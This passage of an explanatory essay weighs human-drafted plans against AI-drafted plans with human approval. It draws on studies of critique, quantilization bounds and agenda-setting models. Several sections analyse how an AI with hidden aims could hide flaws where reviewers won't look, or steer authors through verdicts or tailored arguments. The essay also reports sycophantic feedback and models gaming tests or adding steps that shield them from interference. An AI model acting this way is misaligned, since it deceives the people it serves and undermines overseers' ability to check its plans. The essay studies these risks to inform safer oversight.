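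This weakens the case for a human draft followed by an AI critique. A critic is useful because it can catch what the author missed. If three of the AI's five diagnoses repeated the doctor's, only two could be new. The overlap would also falsely reassure the doctor, because the AI would appear to have reached the same conclusions independently. Everett and colleagues link the drift to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The drift may also explain part of the AI-first group's lead, since those doctors read an analysis that their own guesses had not influenced.

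Still, the comparison covers 58 cases and two patients, and the researchers decided to make it after they noticed the pattern. The gap between 3% and 48% is too wide to be chance, but the model is old, and newer ones may drift less or more. Asking the AI for its own analysis in a separate conversation, before it sees the draft, might avoid the problem.

The trial also didn't test critique alone, since the AI gave the human-first doctors its own diagnoses along with its comments. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) studied a program designed to critique. Medical technologists who used it while identifying antibodies made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases than technologists without any computer support. This is good evidence that critique helps, but it doesn't show whether critique works better than a proposal, because no group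 started from the program's own answer.

### Questions instead of a draft

If drafting helps because it makes people look at the details, something quicker might do the same. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested one possibility on 214 people recruited online. Participants reviewed AI-written plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

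Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Others had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked a button to continue.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. So the raw results show that the assumptions question worked better than the "what if" question, but not that either worked better than no question. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so how useful a safeguard feels may be a poor guide to how well it works.

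The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures. In the raw figures, the assumptions group was the most accurate at telling faulty plans from sound ones, followed by the group with both questions, the control group and the "what if" group. The model exactly reverses this order. It also shows people doing better on the faulty plans, where the raw figures show them doing worse. This could mean that the researchers accidentally coded right answers as wrong in the model, in which case the question about assumptions did beat the control by a wide margin. If the model is correct as printed, the question made people worse. It would be unwise to build a safeguard on this result yet.

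Nobody in the experiment wrote their own plan, so it can't show whether answering a question works as well as writing a draft. It does suggest that making people stop and think is not enough, and that what they think about matters. The pilots who sketched had to decide where to turn rather than answer a general question about risk, and the storm was next to the turning point.

### What a first draft protects against

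Drafting first seems to protect people against one kind of error, in which they accept a machine's mistake because they never looked closely at that part of the problem. The evidence for this is moderate. The pilots' behaviour on the Portland flight supports it and shows how it works, and the radiologists were less influenced by the AI's flags when they had answered first. The direct evidence that drafting first leaves fewer people with a bad plan is much weaker and comes mainly from a few pilots on the San Antonio flight.

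Writing the first draft doesn't protect people from their own mistakes, such as forgetting to check the wind. A critic should catch some of those if it doesn't drift towards the author's view. A first draft also doesn't protect people who abandon it, as some of Weasel's users apparently did.

Whether the protection is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. The radiologists' results allow a rough calculation. If the AI is wrong on 6% of findings, as it was over the whole study, then over 1,000 findings the human-first group would make about 19 extra mistakes where the AI was right and avoid two or three where it was wrong. Drafting first would then be worthwhile only if the avoided mistakes were about eight times as harmful as the extra ones. If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, they would have to be about 50 times as harmful.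 These figures come from small differences between small groups and shouldn't be applied to other fields. But the better the AI gets, the more the case for drafting first depends on rare and very harmful failures.

Some failures are that lopsided. Flying into a Texas thunderstorm is far more than eight times as bad as burning 3% more fuel. But Layton and colleagues designed the San Antonio case to expose the program's weakness, so an airline can't use their results to estimate how often such a case would come up.

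All of these machines' mistakes were also unintentional. The route planner put the aircraft between two storms by accident, and a pilot who looked closely at that part of the map could see the danger. An AI with aims of its own might put the flaw where a reader would be least likely to look. Whether a human draft would help against that is a separate question.

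## What safety does human authorship provide?

Writing the first draft of a plan might give people several kinds of safety that a right to refuse a machine's plan doesn't. It might limit how hard a machine can search for a plan that looks good, or stop the machine from determining which plans people consider. It might also mean that someone understands the reasons for the plan or can answer for it.

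### Choosing among human drafts

An AI planner has to score candidate plans, and the score nearly always leaves something out. The more candidates the system searches, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because of what the score leaves out. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of an AI system that looked for defects. One change to the system's instructions raised an AI judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80%. The new instructions had copied vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

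Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI system called a quantilizer that deliberately searches less hard. It starts from a range of actions that its designers trust, such as what people would be likely to do in the same situation. It ranks those actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises the idea, gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer, which could do so by making another fatal illness more common. Hardly anyone would propose that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it, however well it scores.

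Suppose people would write 1,000 different plans for a job, all equally likely, and one of them would cause a disaster that the score ignores. Someone who picks a plan at random gets the disastrous one 0.1% of the time. A machine that always takes the top-scoring plan could get it every time. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it gets the disastrous one at most 1% of the time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that dropping the low scorers multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q. Expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 10 for the top tenth and 100 for the top hundredth.

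*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in designing AI agents, compares the method to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. But the paper also asks where trusted distributions would come from. One answer is to have people write the plans.

Human drafting gives a simpler version of Taylor's bound. Let p be the probability that a draft written by a person is disastrous, and let an AI system choose among N such drafts. The probability that at least one draft is disastrous is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, Np. The AI can choose a disastrous draft only if there is one, so it does so with probability at most Np.

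If each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the risk of choosing a disastrous one from ten drafts is at most one in 100,000. With a million drafts, that upper limit rises to 1, so it offers no protection. If the drafts are independent, about 63% of such batches contain a disastrous one. No organisation's staff will write a million drafts, but an AI planner can consider a million candidates and show people only the one it selects.

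The bound holds for any AI, even one that deliberately picks the most harmful draft. An AI that scores plans sensibly will do much better. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of choosing a particular plan when a machine draws N independent candidates and takes the top scorer. It is F<sup>N</sup> − G<sup>N</sup>, where F is the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than that plan and G is the probability that it scores lower. Compared with a single draft, choosing among ten makes a disastrous plan almost ten times as likely if it outscores everything else, but about 50 times less likely if half of all drafts outscore it.

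*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in robot simulations. An AI model proposed up to 75 movements for a robot arm, a scoring program predicted the result of each, and the robot made the top-scoring one. The researchers added errors to the predictions, for example by randomly shifting objects' predicted positions, typically by about ten centimetres. In one test, the program could choose only movements it predicted to be safe. It still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. No filter based on the same predictions could have caught these movements.

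Across all 60 tasks, however, the share of attempts with a safety violation fell slightly, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate scorer it fell to 4.5%, so the flawed scorers delivered only about a fifth of the possible gain in safety. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that searching harder keeps helping if huge scoring errors are rare compared with huge differences in real quality. If such errors are relatively common, searching harder stops helping and can start to do harm.

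### What the bound leaves out

The most important assumption behind Np is that people's plans are safe to begin with. If one draft in 50 is disastrous, choosing among ten could lead to disaster up to 20% of the time. The risk also adds up across decisions. An organisation that makes 100 choices a day, each with a risk of one in 100,000, could have up to a 36.5% chance of disaster within a year.

The AI must also do nothing but select. If it rewrites a draft, p no longer describes the result, and even a critic that only comments can steer the author towards the plan it rates highest. The AI must choose between whole plans, because picking the best of ten options at each of five steps amounts to choosing among 100,000 plans. This may partly explain why quantilizers do badly in repeated games, a weakness that MIRI acknowledges.

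Taylor's bound also holds only if the effects missing from the score are mainly harms. Suppose that one human plan in 1,000 does enormous good and another does equally enormous harm. People's plans then look harmless on average, but a machine that selects among them could keep the harmful one and discard the good one. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy people without selecting, which in planning would mean taking one person's draft as it stands. The blog post *when to use quantilization* suggests that hidden effects this extreme are the realistic case for an AI with a fully general task, because its actions can have far-reaching consequences.

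Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games. They did better than systems that maximised the score in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. In that game, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximising system leaned forward and fell over. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of them, pinball, was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. These were small experiments, but they suggest that much of the safety came from copying people rather than from choosing carefully among their actions.

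The best reply to the argument from weak search is that an AI can search weakly too. It could imitate the plans people write and pick a fairly good one at random, so nobody would need to draft any. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this might fail. In a situation unlike any in its training data, an imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to things that no person would ever do. A second system told to score highly while staying close to the imitator can then exploit those possibilities. In the simplest case, the imitator very occasionally takes an action that a person never would, and the second system does the same because it stays as close as possible to the imitator by copying it exactly.

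In the researchers' theory, more training data helps only very slowly, because simple but unprecedented situations keep turning up. When they trained a real language model in this way, the result was bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, but they couldn't test the ideal version because it needs too much computation to build.

Human drafts therefore have an advantage, because they come from the people the designers trust rather than from a copy. But the advantage shrinks as copies improve, and it lasts only while N, the number of drafts, stays small. *Embedded Agency* warns that quantilization has a setting people can turn up for better performance at greater risk, until it fails, possibly without warning. The number of drafts is a similar setting, since anyone who gets a better plan from ten drafts will wonder whether 1,000 would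 produce an even better one.

Having people approve an AI's plans could in principle be as safe as having people write them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the AI's plans is disastrous and the reviewer catches 99% of those. The remaining risk is one in 100,000, the same as for choosing among ten human drafts. But the 99% catch rate is hard to maintain, because an AI that searches for plans reviewers will approve tends to find the ones whose faults they miss.

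### Who decides what is on offer

People who only approve plans can reject them, but somebody else chooses which plans they are offered. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power this gives the proposer. Their main example was the US school district, where officials propose a budget and residents vote for or against it. If residents reject it, the district falls back on an amount set in advance by law, which may be zero.

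The model also fits a family holiday. Suppose that a woman wants to spend 4,000 euros on a trip and asks an AI system to plan it. The system's maker earns commission on bookings, so the system would ideally have her spend 10,000. If she refuses its plan, the family stays at home and spends nothing. Suppose also that she dislikes spending too much exactly as much as she dislikes spending too little. Staying at home is 4,000 euros away from what she wants, and so is a trip that costs 8,000, so she will accept anything up to 8,000. The system proposes 8,000 and gets it. If she writes the plan herself, the trip costs 4,000. (In thousands of euros, the status quo is 0, her ideal is 4, the proposer's ideal is 10, and the outcome is 8.)

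Her right to refuse protects her from anything worse than staying at home. But an 8,000-euro trip is only as good for her as staying at home, so the proposer gets all the benefit of having a plan.

The proposer's power depends on what happens after a refusal. If the woman already had a 2,000-euro trip booked, she would accept nothing above 6,000. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge: the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. They also predicted that Oregon school districts would spend more if they had spent little in 1916, because the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its spending that year. The proposer's preferences also matter. If the AI's ideal were 5,000 euros, it would propose 5,000, and the woman would lose little by letting it plan.

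One objection is that real approvers have more options. Rosenthal himself later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (2012), that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The model allows one offer and no counter-offers, whereas the woman can ask the AI for something cheaper and get another itinerary in a minute. If she asks for a 4,000-euro trip and gets one, she has done as well as if she had drafted the itinerary herself.

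This reply is strong when she can see what is wrong and say so, as she can with a price, but weaker when she doesn't know what to ask for. She will find nothing in three polished itineraries to remind her that her father wanted to see his cousin. The voters in the model also know exactly what they are voting on, and she may not. If the trip appears to cost 8,000 euros but costs 10,000 once the family gets there, she has approved something worse than staying at home.

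The woman's ability to write a plan may matter more than whether she writes one. If she could write her own after refusing the AI's, she would no longer be choosing between its plan and nothing. Suppose writing it would take an evening that she values at 1,000 euros. She would then refuse any trip costing more than 5,000. If the AI's plans were also better than hers in other ways, worth another 2,000 to her, it could get her to accept 7,000, but she would be no worse off than if she had written the plan herself. So within the model, she can let the AI write every plan and still be protected, as long as she can still write one herself and the AI knows it.

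An expert proposer may even deserve some extra power. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that a legislature can have good reasons to restrict amendments to the bills its committees write. Committee members learn more about a subject if they expect the rest of the legislature to leave their work alone, and everyone benefits from what they learn. The restriction is worthwhile when the committee wants roughly what the legislature wants. An AI system doesn't need that incentive to learn its subject, but using its plans involves a similar trade-off. A slight tilt can be worth accepting in a much better plan, while a large one may not be.

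The proposers in these models are all people. A school superintendent who wants a bigger budget can sincerely use the same power over voters as an AI system that earns commission. Human drafting therefore protects the person who drafts. When a company's board approves a plan from its own staff, the plan has the staff's preferences built into it, and an AI planner whose aims were closer to the board's would serve the board better.

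### Knowing the reasons

A person who writes a plan knows why each part is there. If a woman who planned her family's trip to Lisbon arrives a day late, she knows at once that they can skip the museum but not the afternoon with a cousin. Someone who picked the itinerary from a list would have to work this out, and might cancel the wrong thing.

The AI can explain its reasons too, perhaps better than a person who drafted a plan in a hurry three months ago. It could also interview her before it starts. If it asked which relatives live near Lisbon, the cousin would be in the plan. For most everyday plans, a few good questions would probably draw out most of what she knows.

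But explanations and interviews cover only what somebody thinks to mention. The pilots who sketched their routes leg by leg noticed, without being asked, how close a turn would take them to the storm, because they had to decide where to turn. The planner's explanations also can't reassure anyone who has reason to distrust it.

Loss of skill is a longer-term concern. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper, Chai and Railton (2025) consider an AI assistant that handles people's daily tasks better than they could. Its owners might lose their skills, or never acquire them, and come to doubt that they are qualified to question its suggestions. That would also weaken their bargaining position, because a person who can no longer write a plan must again choose between the AI's plan and no plan.

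The evidence for this is suggestive so far. Chai and Railton cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people deferred to AI even when they had evidence that it was wrong, which shows deference but not a loss of skill. They also cite a report of rising failure rates in some courses at the University of California, Berkeley, which instructors linked partly to dependence on AI. Other things could have raised those rates, and students who never learned a skill differ from professionals who stop using one.

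People can keep their planning skills without writing every plan. Airline pilots practise landing by hand without landing every flight that way, and a planner could likewise draft one plan in ten. The knowledge a person gains of a particular plan by drafting it is harder to replace. It matters most when the plan is likely to change while people are carrying it out, and when nobody can stop to consult the AI.

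Large organisations weaken the argument further. A hospital director who signs a plan that 40 employees wrote lacks most of the understanding an author would have, and each employee may understand only their own part. If it is acceptable for the director to approve that plan, then approving an AI's plan instead loses something only if the employees would have been available to explain theirs later.

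### Someone to answer for the plan

When a plan goes wrong, the people it hurt usually want to know who was responsible. If a person wrote the plan, their name is on it, and they can explain what they knew and why they chose as they did. Miller made a related point in 1983 when he listed medicolegal advantages among the reasons for having doctors plan and computers critique.

Requiring a person to sign every AI-written plan would make it as clear whom to sue or dismiss as if a person had written it. It would also give reviewers a reason to be careful, because they would be punished for their mistakes. If accountability only meant having someone to punish, people would not need to write the plans themselves.

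Accountability also means having someone who can explain the decision and correct it next time. A reviewer who approved a 60-page plan after 20 minutes may have no explanation except that it looked reasonable. Punishing that reviewer wouldn't make the next plan safer if no one could have found the fault in that time. An author is more likely to know which assumption failed, although authors can forget their reasons or invent better ones afterwards.

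Chai and Railton describe a harder case, in which neither the maker nor the user of an AI system seems to be at fault. Their example is a self-driving car that passed every safety standard but still causes an accident, even though the person supervising it took due care. They suggest that the law might eventually hold AI agents accountable somewhat as it does companies, for example by limiting their resources or their freedom to act. They also point out that it may be hard to tell which agent caused the harm, since one process can involve several agents and their makers keep updating and replacing them.

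Human authorship narrows this gap, because a person chose the course of action, but it doesn't close it. An author who relied on an AI critique could reasonably say that the critic missed the fault, and one who planned carefully may be no more at fault than the supervisor in the car. For most purposes, a reviewer with enough time to review the plan and the authority to refuse it would be nearly as accountable as an author. Where organisations won't give reviewers that time, human drafting has an advantage, because nobody can draft a plan in a few seconds.

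### Honest mistakes and hidden aims

How much safety human authorship provides depends on why the AI's plans might be bad. An honest mistake, such as trusting an infrared sensor on a cloudy day, can turn up anywhere in a plan, including places that reviewers check. If reviewers caught 90% of such mistakes last year, they will probably catch a similar share this year, as long as the plans and the planner haven't changed much. People can also use a second AI system or a simulation to look for these mistakes.

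If a planner has aims of its own and hides the flaws in its plans, people can learn very little from the 90%, because it measures how well they find faults that nobody hid from them. A good record wouldn't prove the planner trustworthy either, since it could write excellent plans for years and save the bad one for an occasion that mattered. Chai and Railton note that existing language models have given misleading information that helped them appear to pass tests.

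Human authorship protects people in a way that approval can't, because an AI that doesn't write the plan can't design it around the reviewer's blind spots. If the AI only chooses among N human drafts, each with probability p of being disastrous, its chance of choosing a disaster is at most Np, however hostile it is.

The protection fails if the AI has another way to influence what happens. A hostile critic that keeps quiet about a fault leaves the author no worse off than having no critic, but one that recommends a harmful change may do real damage. Human drafting keeps hidden aims out of the details that people write, but every plan leaves other decisions to whoever carries it out, which may be the AI. A person can write "book a flat in the old town" and leave the AI to decide which flat to book, on what terms, and who gets the family's passport details. Chai and Railton point out that a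 driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action on the way. They add that an agent which works out its own intermediate steps might include steps that protect it from human interference.

The argument for human authorship is strongest when people seriously doubt the AI's aims, write their plans in detail, and either carry them out themselves or watch closely while the AI does. If they trust its aims and worry only about its mistakes, carefully reviewing its plans before approving them could provide most of the same safety.

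### When people do the harm

All of these arguments treat people as the safe party. But as Chai and Railton point out, the people who design and use AI systems often have dangerous or unjust purposes, and giving those people complete control over AI wouldn't make the world safer. A dictator planning a purge intends harm, so far more than one in a million of the dictator's plans would be disastrous. Having to write the plan would slow the dictator down, but an AI critic could then fix the faults that might have made it fail. If AI wrote the plans instead, a planner that refused to write this one would be at least some obstacle.

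Well-meaning people also write dangerous plans. One of the pilots who sketched a route without a suggestion from the computer still chose the gap between the storms. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, fewer than half of the plans that staff wrote under time pressure were viable. Not every unviable plan ends in disaster, but it would be odd to call those plans a trusted distribution.

Refusing to use better plans also causes harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody did anything unusual. Suppose a health service treats a million patients a year, and AI-written treatment plans would save two more lives per 1,000 patients than plans that doctors draft and revise after an AI critique. Keeping the doctors as drafters would then cause 2,000 more deaths a year. Suppose also that the only danger in the AI's plans is a hidden flaw that would kill 100,000 patients, and that human drafting would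 certainly prevent it. The expected deaths are equal if the chance of such a flaw is 2% a year. If the chance is lower, requiring doctors to draft the plans causes more deaths than it prevents.

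## When does the critic become the real author?

An AI system that only picks among a few human drafts can't choose a disastrous plan unless somebody has written one. A critic has more influence because its comments change what the author writes next. If the critic is much more capable than the author, it may end up choosing most of the plan.

Suppose the woman planning her family's trip to Lisbon uses an AI critic whose maker earns commission from a hotel by the river. She drafts a plan with a flat in the old town, and the critic points out that the building has no lift. She finds a flat with a lift, and the critic points out that it is above a bar. The third flat is quiet but too far from the metro for her father. She tries a small hotel, but the rooms are tiny. Then she tries the hotel by the river, and the critic has no objections.

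Although she typed every word of the plan, the critic chose the hotel by the river as much as if it had written the plan itself. It found fault with every draft except the one it preferred. Its objections were all true, but it didn't mention that this hotel is overpriced.

### Twenty verdicts

A critic can determine the final plan without giving reasons. Suppose it only answers yes or no to each draft. Twenty answers can form 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, sequences. If each sequence would lead the author to a different final plan, the critic can select any one of about a million plans, much as the answers in the game Twenty Questions single out one object.

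That is enough to undo the protection of having only a few drafts. Suppose a critic that tosses a coin for each verdict, without reading anything, leaves the author with a disastrous plan one time in a million. Twenty tosses can produce 1,048,576 sequences of verdicts, all equally likely, so the plans they lead to have an average chance of disaster of one in a million. A hostile critic that reads the drafts is in effect choosing among those plans. The risk is then at most the number of plans times that average, or about 1.05, which rules nothing out. With ten verdicts there are only 1,024 sequences, so the risk is at most about one in 1,000. With five, it is at most 32 in a million.

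The critic can choose among all million plans only if it can predict how the author will respond and each verdict halves the plans she is still considering. That could happen if she took a rejection to rule out a whole class of plans, so that a no to one flat made her give up on half the places she had in mind. If she took it to mean only that this draft wasn't good enough, and wrote another from scratch, 20 rejections would let the critic choose among at most 21 drafts. The risk would then be at most 21 in a million. Most authors are probably somewhere in between, because they guess why a draft was rejected and avoid that in the next one.

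Written criticism removes the guesswork because it can name the hotel. Even if each word carried only as much information as one verdict, a 500-word page would carry 25 times as much as the 20 verdicts.

A critic with good aims and better judgement will use its influence to improve the plan, which is why people want one. But these improvements also make the plan less the author's own. She can benefit from the critic's judgement and still protect her authorship only if she can check the changes she makes.

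### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less about the options will usually approve the subordinate's recommendation for fear of picking something worse.

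In their model, the boss finds out which project is best with probability E, and then chooses it. Otherwise the boss relies on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e. The boss's favourite project is worth B to the boss, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the boss on average, where α measures how well their interests match. The boss's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

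Here the author is the boss and the critic is the subordinate. Suppose the author can assess one criticism in five and the critic is always informed, so E is 0.2 and e is 1. The critic then has real authority over 80% of the changes, although the author has formal authority over all of them. If α is 0.9, the author gets 92% of the best possible result. If α is only 0.3, she gets 44%, which is still more than the 20% she would get by acting only on criticism she could assess. Deferring can therefore be sensible even when the critic has rather different aims, and telling authors to use their own judgement may change little.

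In the model, α is always above zero, so following the subordinate is better on average than doing nothing. A hostile critic could make α negative, and the author should then ignore any criticism she can't check. But she would know to do this only if she knew the critic was hostile.

Writing a draft probably raises E, because the author learns about the problem before any advice arrives. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors, who usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report if they don't get involved before it reaches them. Overload and urgency shift real authority to the critic. A planner with 30 criticisms to answer by noon will accept many of them unread.

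A more reliable critic could also make authors less informed. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can let either a person or an AI system decide. If the organisation wants the person to put effort into learning about the options, it is more likely to let them decide and invests less in making the AI reliable.

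### What authors do with criticism

Authors may be able to judge less of the criticism than they think. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students on a data science course 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then made eight suggestions about each draft, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. For example, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results.

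Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. About 31% of these students accepted all eight suggestions, and half of those took less than a minute. The students had finished their own drafts shortly before, but this did little to protect them from accepting flawed suggestions.

A second group had to write a reason for every decision. They accepted only 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones. This simple rule led them to reject much more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, though many of their reasons were thin ("extra evidence always nice"). However, this was a classroom exercise with little at stake, and half the advice was deliberately bad. People who use a critic that is nearly always right might check it even less.

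Professionals seem to resist more. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's automated reviewer. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), more experienced academics were less likely to edit their peer reviews after receiving AI comments. One participant reported, "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

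Neither result shows whether people ignored the right comments, and ignoring comments at random helps little. If the author in the 20-verdict example ignored half the verdicts at random, a critic that could see which ones she ignored would need about 40 verdicts to reach the same plan.

### Steering

An AI system can also deliberately change a choice someone has already recorded. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. The stocks were about equally good, so no ranking was wrong.

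When the system used the same arguments for everyone, 35.0% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 59.2% when it tailored the arguments to each person's circumstances and values. People who received tailored arguments felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the system as any more correct or trustworthy. An organisation would have missed this greater influence if it had monitored its critic by asking authors how much they trusted it.

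This system openly argued for an answer, which a critic may not do, and people might be harder to sway when one option is clearly better. But most plans include many choices between options that are about equally good, such as five decent hotels, and a critic that earns commission needs to influence only those choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), AI agents with hidden incentives also moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices more often than a neutral agent did.

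People may not notice the critic's influence. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an AI that offered opinionated suggestions felt in control throughout, even as the suggestions shaped which ideas went into their text. That AI suggested wording as people wrote, so it had more opportunity to steer them than a critic that comments only on a finished draft.

### Flattery

A critic can also fail by telling authors what they want to hear. The AI in the doctors' trial drifted towards the doctors' own answers, and newer models still soften their feedback to authors. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a statement that the user had written them. When the tone differed, the feedback to the declared author was more positive 79.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected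 by chance. Instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement lowered the figure to 64.4%.

The figure was 45.6% when the user claimed not to have written the work. An author who wants a franker critique could therefore try presenting the draft as someone else's.

In discussions of public policy, though, people rated the franker, accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the model's default. In a separate study, 198 people each drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one version of the model. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions. The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, so even an excellent critic may have had little to add.

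*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that flattery does less damage than people fear. Its 1,500 participants faced tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to an AI system. The system gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

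The likely explanation is that useful information got through despite the flattery. When the researchers told the system to flatter more, it made people's choices converge less. This is reassuring about the quality of AI advice but less so about authorship, because a system can warmly agree with people and still move them towards similar choices.

Other critics find fault with everything. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged that correct code failed its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse. A critic that rejects every draft can't guide an author to a particular plan, because its verdicts don't depend on what she writes, but it can make her abandon a good one.

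### A critic that can't plan

A critic that recognises bad plans but can't write good ones might be safer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early OpenAI paper, distinguished between the abilities to produce an answer, recognise a good one, and explain what is wrong with a bad one. For instance, criticising a poor story is easier than writing a good one. The paper also predicted that models would recognise some flaws they couldn't put into words, as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how.

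More recent work confirms that recognizing a right answer doesn't require the ability to produce one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a certain kind of model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right one grows by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that starts near zero can stay near zero.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores. After training on a changed fact, a model gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one as well. A critic with this weakness might approve a plan to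 visit a museum based on its old opening hours.

A critic can help even a better problem-solver. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a small model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems criticised a larger model's answers, and the larger model's score rose from 71.67% to 75%. If the set included the usual 30 problems from each of two years of the contest, that is a gain of only two problems. This supports the possibility that a weak critic can be useful, but the gain is too small to show much about how useful.

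Anyone who can produce enough drafts can turn a critic into a planner by submitting drafts until the critic approves one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined several unreliable checkers and used them to choose among 100 answers from one model. Average accuracy rose from 68.4% for a single answer to 87.7%, slightly above the average for o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. A perfect checker would have reached 91.9%, because none of the 100 answers was right for the remaining questions. When a person supplies the drafts, a critic that gives verdicts without hints can find only plans the person might have written anyway, and few people will write 100 drafts.

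Today's AI critics can usually plan well too. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, and they expect it to improve at both jobs together. They also watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks. Anyone who won't let a model draft plans because its aims might be bad has the same reason to distrust its criticism.

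It is also unclear how far people can rely on such a critic's approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's language models, argues that for coding agents reliable checking has become harder than writing, partly because any test only approximates what people want. Both can be true, because a critic can show that a plan is bad by finding one fault but has to rule out every fault to show that it is good. Authors should therefore give more weight to a specific objection they can check than to a critic's failure to object.

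### Restricting the critic

The most obvious restriction is to let the critic name faults but not suggest alternatives. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes an AI writing system with a rule of this kind. Its critic sees the draft but not the sources, writes at most 1,000 words, and leaves all rewriting to the AI that composed the draft. It also scores each draft out of 100 and typically sends back anything below 85. The critic can still have a lot of influence over the draft, both through its 1,000 words of comments and through its scores. Three whole-number scores from 0 to 100 have 1,030,301 possible combinations, about as many as 20 yes-or-no verdicts.

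The rule also removes some of the most useful advice. ATTENDING's warning about thiopental was more helpful because the program raised ketamine as an alternative. An expert can often think of an alternative without help, but a novice may know only that the plan is bad.

The case for making authors revise their own work is stronger. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had language models revise 86 essays using feedback from human experts. The results differed greatly from both the original drafts and the revisions people had made, and they shifted in the same direction whichever model did the revising. Revising by hand takes authors longer, but it lets them see what each criticism changes.

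Limiting the number of rounds works well when the critic can only say yes or no. Three verdicts can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most eight in a million, but even a single round of free text puts no such limit on the risk. Once the rounds run out, the author also can't have her corrections checked. If she moves the museum to Tuesday and it now clashes with lunch at the cousin's, the critic can't tell her.

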